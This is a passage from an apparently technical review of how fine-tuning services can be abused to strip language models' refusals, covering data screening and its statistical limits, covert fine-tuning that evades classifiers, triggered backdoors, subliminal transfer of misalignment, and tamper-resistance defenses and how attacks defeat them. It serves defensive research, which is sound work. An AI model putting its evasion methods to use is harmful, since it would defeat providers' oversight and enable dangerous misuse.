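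*Position (2026)* trained models on unusual but harmless preferences and classified 5.9% and 4.5% of their coherent answers as misaligned. Rates this low are hard to interpret without the original model's rate on the same questions, which can be high. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike (2026)*, which covers eight open models and thirteen datasets, one misalignment rate was 13.5% before training and 13.7% afterwards. All eight models also became less coherent on average. A provider testing for emergent misalignment should compare answers to the same questions before and after training, and count incoherent answers separately.

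### What OpenAI still offers

Most of these attacks used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which the company is closing in stages. Organizations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start since May 7, 2026. On July 2, OpenAI also cut off organizations that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The final cutoff for new jobs is January 6, 2027. OpenAI did not cite security as a reason in its notice.

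Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they're based on. OpenAI has scheduled several older models for retirement on October 23, 2026, including fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano, as well as the version of GPT-4 that Pelrine and colleagues attacked. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the 2023 results on the same hosted models.

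Some existing models may remain unsafe after new jobs end. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment (2026)* names GPT-4.1 as the largest frontier model that the public could fine-tune through OpenAI, and the full-size GPT-4.1 isn't on the October list. A customer who has removed its refusals can keep using the result after January 2027 unless OpenAI finds it. The timetable also applies only to OpenAI. In 2026, Antonelli and colleagues used another company's service, Tinker, to remove a large open model's refusals.

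### Added risk compared with open models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards without asking a provider. Researchers did this to Llama 2 in the 2023 experiments, and Zhan and colleagues used an existing uncensored version of it. A person who can get what they want from such a model has little reason to risk using an account with a provider that may keep records. A fine-tuning API therefore adds to the risk of deliberate misuse mainly when the hosted model can do something harmful that open models can't.

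That gap existed in 2023, when the GPT-4 attack combined the abilities of the best model available with the compliance of a much weaker one. *Jailbreak-Tuning (2025)* concludes that companies and policymakers should treat the release of any tunable model as the release of an equally capable "evil twin" without safeguards. This is a sensible assumption for a provider deciding whether to offer fine-tuning of its strongest model. The added risk is smaller for an older model that open models have matched, so a provider should repeat the comparison whenever it makes a new model tunable or a stronger open model appears.

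The comparison leaves out an advantage of hosting. A provider can inspect the training data, test the fine-tuned model, monitor its answers and shut it down, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. The size of this advantage depends on whether the checks work against someone trying to get past them.

Attackers' access to open models also doesn't justify neglecting the other two cases. A school whose chatbot has lost its refusals, or a company that trained on poisoned support conversations, wouldn't have downloaded a harmful model, so the provider's service created that risk for them.

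## Screening the training data a customer uploads

A provider's first chance to stop malicious fine-tuning is to screen the customer's file before training. The provider can judge each example separately, look for patterns across the whole file, or consider what the same account has done before.

| What the provider examines | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Each example | Openly harmful requests and answers, whether the customer wrote them or an outsider planted them | Examples that would look normal in a harmless file |
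| The whole dataset | Patterns that only show across many examples | Patterns nobody thought to look for, and weak patterns in small files |
| The account's history | Repeated rejections, and training split over several jobs | A first attempt, or one from a new or stolen account |

### What providers say they check

Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* covers GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4 on its Azure cloud service. Before training, an automatic check screens the customer's data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds such content above severity thresholds that customers can't change, the job fails and the customer learns which categories were responsible. If the data pass, Microsoft trains the model and then tests it in simulated conversations.

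These four categories (violence, sex, hate and self-harm) leave out several of the harms that Pelrine and colleagues produced in GPT-4. A training file can contain conspiracy theories, private e-mail addresses or code with an attacker's web address without falling into any of the four.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 categories for checking the finished model's behavior, including propaganda, illicit advice and sensitive data. The rules for the training file are less clear. In *Fine-tuning blocked*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer complained that the company had never clearly explained what triggers its "unsafe training file" error. Another customer, in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, had checked a file with OpenAI's public moderation tool, which flagged hardly anything. The customer asked whether the fine-tuning check was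 stricter or added up small risks across the file.

Complaints like these are weak evidence of how often a check goes wrong, because outsiders can't see the files and satisfied customers seldom post. But they do show that secret rules leave an honest customer guessing what to fix, even though they also make the check harder for an attacker to study.

### Where to set the threshold

Some honest customers need training data that a content filter flags. A company building a tool to recognize threats, for example, has to train it on threats. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025), a post on Microsoft's support forum, describes a classifier whose training file failed because the check found 70 violent items, which Ayala called essential. Ayala's organization already had permission to modify the content filters on its deployed models, but that permission didn't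 cover the training data.

Two filters can also disagree about the same data. Cohen (2024), in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*, reported that Azure rejected a dataset for violence but OpenAI's moderation tool did not. The error message Cohen quoted gave the category but did not identify the lines responsible.

Long files make false alarms hard to avoid. If a filter wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless examples, it will flag about ten in a harmless file of 2,000. If one flag were enough to reject a file, fewer than 1 in 20,000 such files would pass. The provider therefore has to tolerate some flags. If it allows up to 20 per file, it will reject fewer than 2 in 1,000 of these harmless files.

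That tolerance also helps an attacker. If the filter catches 90% of openly harmful examples, a file of 2,000 examples that includes ten of them will still pass about 69% of the time. In 2023, ten harmful examples were enough to remove most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, although they might do less when mixed with so many harmless ones. Grading examples by severity reduces the problem, because the provider can stop a job over one extreme example and still tolerate some mild ones.

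Attackers can also revise a rejected file and resubmit it. If each version has an independent 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one of twenty versions will pass. Microsoft doesn't charge for jobs that fail the data check, which is fair to honest customers but also makes repeated attempts cheap. Error messages that list the flagged lines help an innocent customer find planted examples, but they also show an attacker what to change. A provider could give full details for each of the first few failures and have a person review later ones.

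Providers also need to test changes to their checks. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported that a model trained on a dataset had passed OpenAI's safety tests, but a later model trained on the same dataset with the same settings failed. A reply said OpenAI had released an update to prevent this from happening again. Running the changed check on a fixed set of harmless files before each release would catch many such problems before customers do.

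### The limit on pointwise screening

Pointwise screening judges each example separately. If every example in a malicious file could equally well have come from a harmless file, even a better pointwise filter can't tell the two files apart.

To see why, suppose a screener has to distinguish a fair coin from one that lands heads 60% of the time after seeing only one toss. The best rule is to flag heads, which catches the biased coin 60% of the time and wrongly flags the fair one 50% of the time. No rule can make the gap between those two rates larger than 10 percentage points, because a fair coin also often lands heads.

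A thousand tosses are a different matter. A fair coin should give about 500 heads, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000\times 0.5\times 0.5}\approx 15.8$. If the screener counts 600, the distance from the expected number is

$$z=\frac{600-500}{15.8}\approx 6.3$$

standard deviations. A fair coin gives 600 heads or more about once in 7 billion such series. A screener that rejected any series with at least 550 heads would make the wrong decision less than once in a thousand series with either coin, although none of the tosses is suspicious.

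The same reasoning applies to text. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability of example $x$ in harmless files and $p_1(x)$ its probability in malicious ones. A pointwise rule amounts to a set $F$ of examples that it flags, and

$$P_1(F)-P_0(F)\;\le\;\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \left|p_1(x)-p_0(x)\right|$$

The left side is the share of malicious examples the rule catches minus the share of harmless ones it wrongly flags. If the attacker uses only ordinary examples, in close to their usual proportions, the right side is close to zero. The bound holds for any rule, including the judgment of an expert who reads one example at a time.

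A provider that flags every head and then counts the flags is testing the whole dataset, not screening pointwise. This test works only because someone already knew to count heads.

An attacker who trains a model on plain harmful requests and answers doesn't meet the limit's condition, so the limit doesn't apply. Filters stop such files, as OpenAI's did when Pelrine and colleagues submitted openly harmful examples. Screening is therefore still worthwhile, because it stops the easiest attacks and forces other attackers to use methods that take more skill.

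### Covert fine-tuning on a commercial service

Training data that looks harmless can still have harmful effects. In one of the 2023 attacks by Qi and colleagues, moderation tools did not flag the training examples, according to a policy brief from Stanford University's HAI institute. Later researchers set out to defeat such checks.

In *Covert Malicious Finetuning*, Halawi and colleagues (2024) used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train a version of GPT-4 that acted on harmful instructions 99% of the time. They report that the attack avoided detection by dataset inspection, safety evaluations, and input and output classifiers. In *Fundamental Limitations in Pointwise Defences of LLM Finetuning APIs*, a study with the UK AI Security Institute, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) used the same service to obtain answers to harmful multiple-choice questions, with training examples that each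 looked harmless on its own. They also evaded a stronger monitor that they had built themselves.

The second result tests the limit better. Davies and colleagues found that their monitor did catch other fine-tuning attacks, and they argue that a provider could easily flag the training examples or later conversations from earlier attacks as suspicious. A training example can look strange without looking harmful, so a provider that screens for both strangeness and harm will catch more.

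But the second result is also narrower, because it covers only multiple-choice answers, which are much less useful to a criminal than a full set of instructions. The study shows that dangerous information can get past pointwise checks, but not that an attacker could extract long answers as easily.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Research on topics other than fine-tuning attacks also suggests that reading the examples isn't enough. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on text that has nothing to do with the trait. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, named the owl as its favorite animal 12% of the time before training and more than 60% of the time after training on number sequences from a teacher told to prefer owls.

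Misalignment also passed from teacher to student through filtered numbers. When the teacher was a GPT-4.1 model trained on insecure code, its student gave misaligned answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the control models. When the teacher instead wrote solutions to school math problems and the researchers removed every wrong or suspicious one, the student's rate was about 8%, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

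Putting the numbers generated by the owl-preferring teacher model in a model's prompt, without training on them, had no effect. A language model used to review the file would therefore probably not detect the trait either, even if training on the file would give that same model the trait.

The effect has an important condition: teacher and student must share a base model, or have base models that behave almost identically. Among the OpenAI models tested, only GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o passed traits to each other, and they reportedly started from the same parameters. A theorem in the paper helps explain this. In outline, suppose both models start with the same parameters and training changes the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Its outputs on any input then change by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how each output responds to each parameter. A student that takes one small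 step to match those outputs, with squared error as its loss, changes its parameters by an amount $\Delta_S$ proportional to $J^\top J\Delta_T$. The two changes therefore satisfy

$$\Delta_S\cdot\Delta_T\;\propto\;\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2\;\ge 0$$

so the student never moves against the teacher's change, and almost always moves partly along it, whatever the text is about. If the models started from different parameters, they would have different matrices and the argument would fail. The theorem covers a single small step and doesn't predict how strong the trait will become.

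Researchers dispute how widely subliminal learning occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues studied it in open models, mainly two with 4 and 7 billion parameters (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026). The effect usually peaked at a middling LoRA rank (the number of columns in the adapter's matrix $B$) and disappeared when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the standing instructions. One Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the standing instructions used in training, but in only 12.9% with none.

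The title is broader than these experiments can support. They covered preferences for animals, trees and bands, and Nief and colleagues concentrated on open models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its fine-tuning. The original researchers also found the effect in a small network that classifies handwritten digits, where LoRA has no obvious role. Even if the effect did depend on LoRA, that would give providers little reassurance, since adapters are the cheapest way to serve many customized models. Providers should test a customer's model with the same standing instructions that appear in its training data.

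The shared-base condition helps a provider that keeps its weights secret, because an attacker would normally need a teacher built on that provider's own model. The provider could therefore check whether a new training file contains text that one of its customers' models wrote. Many honest customers will also upload model-written text, since OpenAI recommends in its guide collecting a large model's answers to train a smaller one. Judging by the published tests, training a smaller model this way is less risky than training a model on the output of another version of itself.

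### Testing the whole dataset

Davies and colleagues conclude that research should focus on defenses that consider many examples together. The coin shows how much such a test can gain from a larger file. If a malicious file shifts some measured property by an average of $\delta$ standard deviations per example, the evidence across $n$ examples is about

$$z=\delta\sqrt{n}$$

For the coin, $\delta$ is 0.2, so a thousand tosses give 6.3 standard deviations. But OpenAI accepts files with as few as 10 examples and recommends starting with 50. The same bias would give 0.6 standard deviations with 10 examples and 1.4 with 50, and neither is unusual, though a person can read a file that short in full. A subtler attack with a $\delta$ of 0.05 would need 10,000 examples to reach 5 standard deviations.

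The provider also doesn't know which property to count, so it might measure 10,000 of them in each file, such as word frequencies, sentence lengths and the order of topics. To keep the chance of any false alarm near 1%, it would have to ignore any result less than about 4.9 standard deviations from the expected value. The coin with 600 heads would still stand out, but one with 570 heads, at 4.4 standard deviations, would not.

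The lack of a known baseline for honest files is an even harder problem. Customers fine-tune a model to make it do something unusual, so honest files differ enormously from average text. A law firm's examples will mention plaintiffs far more often than a bakery's. It is better to compare a file with the customer's stated purpose, its earlier uploads or files from similar businesses. Customers worried about poisoning can make this comparison themselves, for instance by checking this month's support conversations against last year's.

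If attacks are rare, even a good test will mostly flag uploads from honest customers. Suppose 100 of 100,000 uploads are malicious, and a test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It flags 90 malicious uploads and 999 honest ones. A flag should therefore lead to a closer look rather than automatic rejection.

Recent research doesn't give much reason to rely on data checks alone. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports a poisoning attack that survived eleven data-level defenses, whichever model had produced the data. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes a defense for the training stage, assumes that a provider can't separate the harmful examples in a file from the harmless ones. That is a cautious assumption for designing a defense, but it doesn't prove that dataset-level tests can't work.

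Training a model adds up what the examples have in common, without the provider having to know in advance what to count. The results of *When Safety Routing Breaks* suggest that the harm from ordinary data doesn't come from a few bad examples, so it may be visible only in the combined effect of the examples. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) accordingly gives the defender the dataset and the model from before and after training. Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, looks for harmful training in the model's internal activity.

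### Looking beyond one file

A customer can spread training over several jobs, since OpenAI's service allows an already fine-tuned model to be fine-tuned again. Pelrine and colleagues badly weakened GPT-4's refusals by training it on two harmless datasets one after the other. A provider should therefore screen the files from all of a model's fine-tuning rounds as one dataset.

This requires keeping records, which can conflict with customers' privacy. For its fine-tuning checks, Microsoft stores only the final verdict on whether a customer may deploy the model, and doesn't keep the training data for that purpose. A provider could instead keep a few summary statistics from each file, along with the number of rejected uploads. It can also learn from how a customer uses the model. Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for Azure OpenAI Service* describes an analysis of prompts and answers for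 harmful content and patterns that suggest misuse.

Account records are useful only if attackers can't easily start again under a new name. Identity checks make starting again harder, and they work even when every example in the file looks innocent. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to newcomers, so an attacker can no longer open an account there and start training, but could still use the account of an organization that already has access.

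## Training so that refusals survive

A provider that finds nothing wrong with a customer's training file still controls how the model learns from it. It can add its own examples, change the training objective, keep some weights fixed, edit the finished model, or start from a model prepared to resist harmful training. None of these methods requires the provider to recognize harmful data. Most of the evidence for them comes from open models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, which researchers trained the way a provider would.

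### Mix in safety examples

The simplest method adds harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, to the customer's examples. If a share $\lambda$ of the combined file consists of safety examples, training minimizes

$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{customer}+\lambda\,L_{safety}$$

where each $L$ is the average loss on that group of examples. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how many examples this takes. They trained an early Meta model, which had no safety training, on 20,000 general instructions plus up to 2,000 safety examples. With no safety examples, 44 of the 50 answers to malicious instructions that they read were unsafe. Adding 500 to 1,000 made the answers much less harmful and changed the scores on three standard benchmarks by less than half a point.

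However, with 2,000 safety examples, the model refused more than half of 50 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as one about killing weeds. Safety examples phrased as questions also gave less protection against harmful requests phrased as instructions, so a provider should include both phrasings.

Bianchi and colleagues added safety to a model that had none, and nobody was trying to remove it. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested the method on models that already refused, as a comparison for its own defense. The table gives the attack success rates. In the "Secret phrase" variant, the provider attaches a hidden phrase to its safety examples, so that the phrase triggers refusals when it later appears beside a harmful request.

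| Model | Customer's data | No defense | Safety examples | Secret phrase | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 1.2% | 7.6% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100 harmful examples | 94.9% | 3.6% | 10.9% | 6.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 conversation summaries, 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 10.3% | 14.6% | 8.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 1,000 conversation summaries, 100 harmful examples | 20.6% | 8.5% | 10.9% | 10.3% |
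| Llama 2 7B | 50,000 general instructions | 86.7% | 80.0% | 83.3% | 6.7% |

In the two rows with summaries, no defense lowered the quality of the summaries by more than a point.

The last row is weak evidence against safety examples, because the researchers seem to have added only ten in every test. Ten out of 50,000 is 0.02%, and Bianchi and colleagues recommend about 3%. The row's high rates also overstate the danger, because Hsu and colleagues counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. Without a defense, the average answer in that row scored only 2.25 on a harm scale from 1 to 5.

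By contrast, compliance in the first two rows is surprisingly low. If a model couldn't tell the provider's 10 harmful requests from the attacker's 100, it would learn to comply with about 100/110, or 91%, of them, but it complied with almost none. Someone should replicate this result before a provider relies on 10 examples to counteract an attacker's 100.

An attacker who expects safety examples in the fine-tuning data can train behavior that those examples don't cover. In their 2024 paper on shallow safety training, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on 100 safety examples, which paired harmful requests with refusals, and 100 harmful requests that contained a trigger and had compliant answers. The model then answered 7.6% of harmful requests without the trigger and 90.9% with it.

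### Hold the opening words in place

Because safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer, the same paper proposes a training objective that makes those words harder to change:

$$L=-\sum_t\frac{2}{\beta_t}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta_t\log r_t\right),\qquad r_t=\frac{P_\Phi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{P_0(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

$P_0$ is the original model's probability for token $t$ and $P_\Phi$ is the probability in the model being trained, so $r_t$ measures how much likelier training has made that token. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta_t$ sets how strict the constraint is at each position. The effect is easier to see in the training step, which is the ordinary one multiplied by

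$$w_t=\frac{2}{1+r_t^{\,\beta_t}}$$

At the start of training, $r_t=1$ and $w_t=1$, so the update is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Qi and colleagues set $\beta_t$ to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 after that. Once training has made the third token ten times more likely, its weight falls to 2/101, or about 2%, so the constraint slows further change but doesn't stop it. A token late in the answer with the same increase keeps 89% of its weight.

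They tested it against three attacks and on harmless data. The table gives attack success rates.

| Training data | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, constrained | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |
| Obedient persona | 79.5% | 8.1% | 83.6% | 9.1% |
| Trigger attack, asked with the trigger | 90.9% | 10.9% | 82.3% | 1.9% |
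| Conversation summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |

The persona attack is a form of covert fine-tuning, so there is some evidence that this method works against such attacks. The other methods in this section mostly lack such evidence.

How much the constraint reduces performance depends on the customer's task. With constrained instead of ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 2's scores fell from 51.7% to 50.1% on summaries and from 99.1% to 98.5% on database queries. On school mathematics, ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7%, but constrained fine-tuning raised it only to 37.4%, removing about a quarter of the gain. The constraint did not lower Gemma's mathematics score. The reduction might be larger for one-word labels, which none of the three tasks required, because the whole answer then falls within the first five tokens.

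These attacks predate the defense, so they weren't designed to get around it. The constraint is loose after the fifth token, so an attacker who knew about it would target later tokens, and Kazdan and colleagues (ICLR 2026) have reported attacks that reach past the opening words. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) protects particular tokens instead of positions. It picks the 50 tokens whose probabilities on harmful questions differ most between versions of a Qwen model with and without safety training. In principle, this could also protect a refusal that comes in the middle of an answer.

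A provider that lets customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly has to keep the original model as $P_0$. If it used the latest version each time, the constraint would reset at the start of every job. Three jobs that each made a compliant opening ten times more likely would then raise its probability from 0.1% to nearly 100%.

### Restrict which weights can move

A provider can also freeze the parts of the network that seem to matter most for refusals. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), a study of six open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, reports that freezing has a useful range of settings when harmful examples get into a customer's data by accident. Freezing doesn't work against an attacker who decides how much of the data is harmful.

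Safe LoRA lets training run normally and then edits the adapter. It needs two versions of the model, one from before safety training and one from after. For each layer, it takes the difference between their weights and builds a matrix from it:

$$V=W_{aligned}-W_{base},\qquad C=\frac{VV^\top}{\lVert V\rVert_F}$$

Here $\lVert V\rVert_F$ is the overall size of $V$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Safe LoRA compares the customer's update $BA$ with $C\,BA$ and, in layers where the two are too dissimilar, replaces $BA$ with $C\,BA$. Hsu and colleagues propose that $V$ captures the direction of safety training, and that updates pointing in other directions endanger it. The method needs no data or further training.

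The paper describes the edit as a projection onto a safety-related subspace, which would keep only the part of the update that lies along $V$. The mathematics doesn't clearly support this. The paper also gives an exact projection, $V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top$, but if $V$ is square and invertible, this is the identity matrix and changes nothing. The matrix $C$ isn't a true projection because it also rescales the update. If $V$ stretched every direction by the same factor $s$, then in a layer with $n$ rows, $C$ would only multiply the update by $s/\sqrt{n}$. With $n=4096$ and $s=0.1$, that leaves 1/640 of the update.

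Real weight differences are less uniform, but part of Safe LoRA's effect may come from nearly deleting the update in the layers it edits. The results for purely harmful data fit this explanation. Hsu and colleagues edited every layer in that test, and Llama 2 ended with the same attack success rate as the original model (3.03%) and almost the same conversation score (6.34 compared with 6.31). A provider testing Safe LoRA should compare it with removing the adapter from the same layers.

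The rows with mixed data are more informative because Safe LoRA could also reduce the model's performance on the customer's task. On Llama 2, editing seven layers cut the attack success rate from 45.5% to 8.8% and lowered the summary score by 0.9 points. Llama 3 required edits to about 35% of its layers. When an honest customer's training data for Llama 3 contained only harmless summaries, Safe LoRA lowered the summary score from 49.0% to 47.6% and barely changed the attack success rate, from 7.3% to 7.0%.

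Hsu and colleagues concede that an attacker who knows the method might get around it, and their main tests don't include such an attacker. On a hosted service, the attacker could shape the update only through the training examples, which is harder than editing weights directly.

### Repair the finished model

Since Safe LoRA works on a trained adapter, a provider can also use it to repair a model after discovering a problem. The provider can compute the update exactly from the weights before and after training, even if it has deleted the customer's data. If the data were purely harmful, the best repair is to discard the update. A more elaborate repair is worthwhile only when the update also contains something the customer legitimately wants.

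Other repairs remove selected weights or retrain the model on safe behavior. In OpenAI's experiments, retraining on 200 harmless examples suppressed emergent misalignment, which is encouraging but doesn't show that a repair would withstand another attack. Retraining on ordinary refusals may restore only the opening words of a refusal. A customer who can fine-tune a repaired model can damage it again, so the provider has to repeat the repair and its tests after every fine-tuning job.

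### Limit the learning rate and the number of steps

Every provider can limit how far training moves the model. If it uses plain gradient steps and caps the length of each gradient at $G$, then $N$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ change the parameters by at most

$$\lVert\Delta\Phi\rVert\le\eta\,N\,G$$

Halving the learning rate does nothing to this bound if the customer can take twice as many steps, so the provider has to limit both. (Common optimizers rescale their steps, which makes the exact bound different but leaves this problem.)

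A limit on training steps can't separate attackers from honest customers, because any limit low enough to stop the attack would also stop ordinary training. In the run described earlier, Llama 2 lost most of its refusals within six steps. Bianchi and colleagues' ordinary training on 20,000 examples took about 600 steps.

Limiting the learning rate protects better against accidents than against a patient attacker. When Hsu and colleagues trained Llama 3 on general instructions at a suitable rate, harmful requests succeeded only about 3 percentage points more often. A higher rate weakened the refusals but also made the model much less useful, so a customer gives up little by accepting a cap. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) attacked models at three learning rates, the highest ten times the lowest. Harmfulness rose at all three when training continued for thousands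 of steps.

Limits work better when harmful examples are also scarce. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried an attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data in *TamperBench*, a common test of resistance to tampering. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1 by how useful they are for a harmful request. Without any special defense, Qwen3 8B scored 0.56, compared with 0.81 in a full-strength attack, and Llama 3 8B scored 0.39, compared with 0.83. Because they changed both limits at once, the results don't show how much each contributed. Only a data filter could enforce the 2% limit.

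### Prepare the model beforehand

The remaining approach changes the model before any customer touches it. Vaccine, published in 2024, trains the model to refuse while disturbing its internal activity. The hope is that refusals which survive this disturbance will also survive fine-tuning. Zloczower and colleagues write the general form as

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L_{align}(\theta+\delta)+\lambda L_c(\theta)$$

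where $L_{align}$ is the loss on refusals and ordinary answers together, and $L_c$ is the loss on ordinary tasks alone. The inner maximum looks for the most damaging disturbance $\delta$ in an allowed set $\Delta$, and training then makes the model behave well despite it. In Vaccine, the disturbance acts on the activations instead of the weights.

Some methods rehearse the attack itself:

$$L(\theta)=L_{align}(\theta)+\lambda R(\theta'),\qquad \theta'=\text{SimAttack}(\theta)$$

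The provider simulates harmful fine-tuning, which turns $\theta$ into $\theta'$, and $R$ penalizes unwanted properties of $\theta'$. Booster simulates a single harmful step and penalizes how much that step improves the model's fit to harmful answers. TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) simulates many steps. RepNoise pushes the model's internal activity on harmful text toward random noise, without simulating an attack.

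A few methods aim to make harmful training ruin the model rather than to prevent such training from working. SDD, for example, teaches the model to answer harmful requests with fluent but irrelevant text. Later training it to give harmful answers is supposed to damage its general ability to follow instructions.

Zloczower and colleagues point out that fifteen such defenses share a weakness. The provider prepares for a disturbance of limited size or an attack of limited length, but the attacker then chooses how long to train.

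### Testing whether the preparation lasts

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2025) presented TAR as a safeguard that attackers couldn't remove even after hundreds of fine-tuning steps. Its main use was to suppress knowledge relevant to weapons. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2025) repeated the tests of TAR and RepNoise, using only the types of attack that the defenses were claimed to withstand.

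The researchers first reran three of TAR's original attacks with the original code, five times each with different random seeds. Before the attacks, the defended model scored about 25% on multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, which is what guessing would give. The best run of each attack raised the score above 60%, close to that of the undefended model. The original RepNoise tests had used training data in a fixed order. When the researchers shuffled the data, the worst of five runs at two of the three learning rates produced a model almost as harmful as an undefended one. In both cases, the published results fell within the range of the reruns, so the original tests were accurate but had sampled too few outcomes.

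Replacing the original training program with a widely used one made the attacks more reliable. Qi and colleagues traced TAR's apparent strength partly to unstable training: the first few steps produced very large gradients, which seemed to wreck the model before it could recover the suppressed knowledge. Starting training more gradually avoided this, so an attacker who understood why the defense worked could defeat it with an ordinary adjustment.

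Neither defense removed the harmful information. RepNoise models answered harmful questions again after training on 100 harmless examples, so the defense would also fail when an honest customer fine-tuned the model. TAR models regained much of the suppressed knowledge after training on biology text that the defense was not meant to affect. The average reported in the TAR paper also obscured some of the weakness, because it covered 28 attacks, 20 of which were variants of the same fine-tuning, and an attacker needs only the one that works best.

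*A Few Steps Further* tests defenses against an attacker who continues the same fine-tuning attack for longer. Zloczower and colleagues applied six defenses, including Vaccine, Booster and SDD, to four open models and attacked each at three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. Each run made three passes through 9,000 harmful examples. In every run, the defended model ended more harmful than it started, by an average of 0.37 on the StrongREJECT scale. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended one at 0.528. With Vaccine, Llama 2's score rose from 0.013 to 0.393, and its general ability improved during the attack.

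Only the combination of Zephyr 7B and the VAA defense held, staying at or below 0.069 throughout. But the defended Zephyr started at only 42.5% on a test of general ability, compared with 66.4% for the undefended version, so the attacker was working with a much weaker model. Each run also used a single random seed, and the reruns of TAR and RepNoise show how much the seed can matter.

Defenses are hard to compare across papers because researchers use different models, data and measures, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also notes. TamperBench uses one procedure for 21 models and nine attacks. For each pair of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues ran 40 trials to find the most harmful settings, and counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Every model, including five with published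 defenses, reached a StrongREJECT score above 0.74 under at least one attack.

They also rebuilt seven defenses and applied each to three 8-billion-parameter models. On the two instruction-tuned models, Booster, SDD and two other defenses left the average harm score under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered that score from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. T-Vaccine (a later version of Vaccine) and CTRL cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from 38–46% to 7–9%, and the attacked models still scored at least 0.70 for harm.

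Preparation works better against the limited attack, which uses 64 steps and 2% harmful data. Hossain and colleagues adjusted Booster and a version of TAR for this attack, then let the attacker search for new settings against the defended models. Booster lowered the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3 8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the Llama 3 base model. The TAR version lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on the Llama 3 chat model. Booster also took a substantial 8 points off the Llama 3 chat model's MMLU-Pro score before any customer had trained it. Against the full-strength attack, the same adjusted defenses left harm scores of at least 0.82.

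### Hosted training and open weights

A provider that publishes its weights gives up every method in this section except preparation. It can't add safety examples to someone else's training run, enforce an objective or repair a model on a computer it doesn't control. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) notes that access rules and controls on inputs and outputs also stop working. The attacker can train for as long as they like, try many seeds and keep the best result, so the full-strength tests are the relevant ones.

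Attackers may not need fine-tuning to get past a model's refusals. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) used known jailbreak methods, without fine-tuning, on safeguarded open models. Success rates rose from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* similarly argues that people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal activity more easily than they can retrain it. A developer who has shown only that a model resists harmful training has therefore not accounted for easier attacks.

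On a hosted service, the provider decides how long anyone can train, so a defense that works only against short attacks may still be worth using. As with data screening, the limit on training has to apply to the total across all of a model's fine-tuning jobs. TamperBench doesn't settle which combination of defenses a service should choose, because it concentrates on those applied before fine-tuning and leaves out those that providers can apply during or after it.

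Qi and colleagues suggest that developers specify what attacks their safeguards withstand, as manufacturers do when they rate safes. One common rating means a safe withstands an expert with ordinary burglary tools for fifteen minutes. A provider could likewise claim that its model keeps refusing after a stated number of fine-tuning steps on data with at most 2% harmful examples. Covert fine-tuning would undermine that claim, because the provider can't count harmful examples that look harmless.

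## Auditing a fine-tuned model before and after release

A provider that can't recognize the harmful examples in a customer's file can still test the fine-tuned model. The attack is useful only if that model does something harmful, and the model runs on the provider's own machines.

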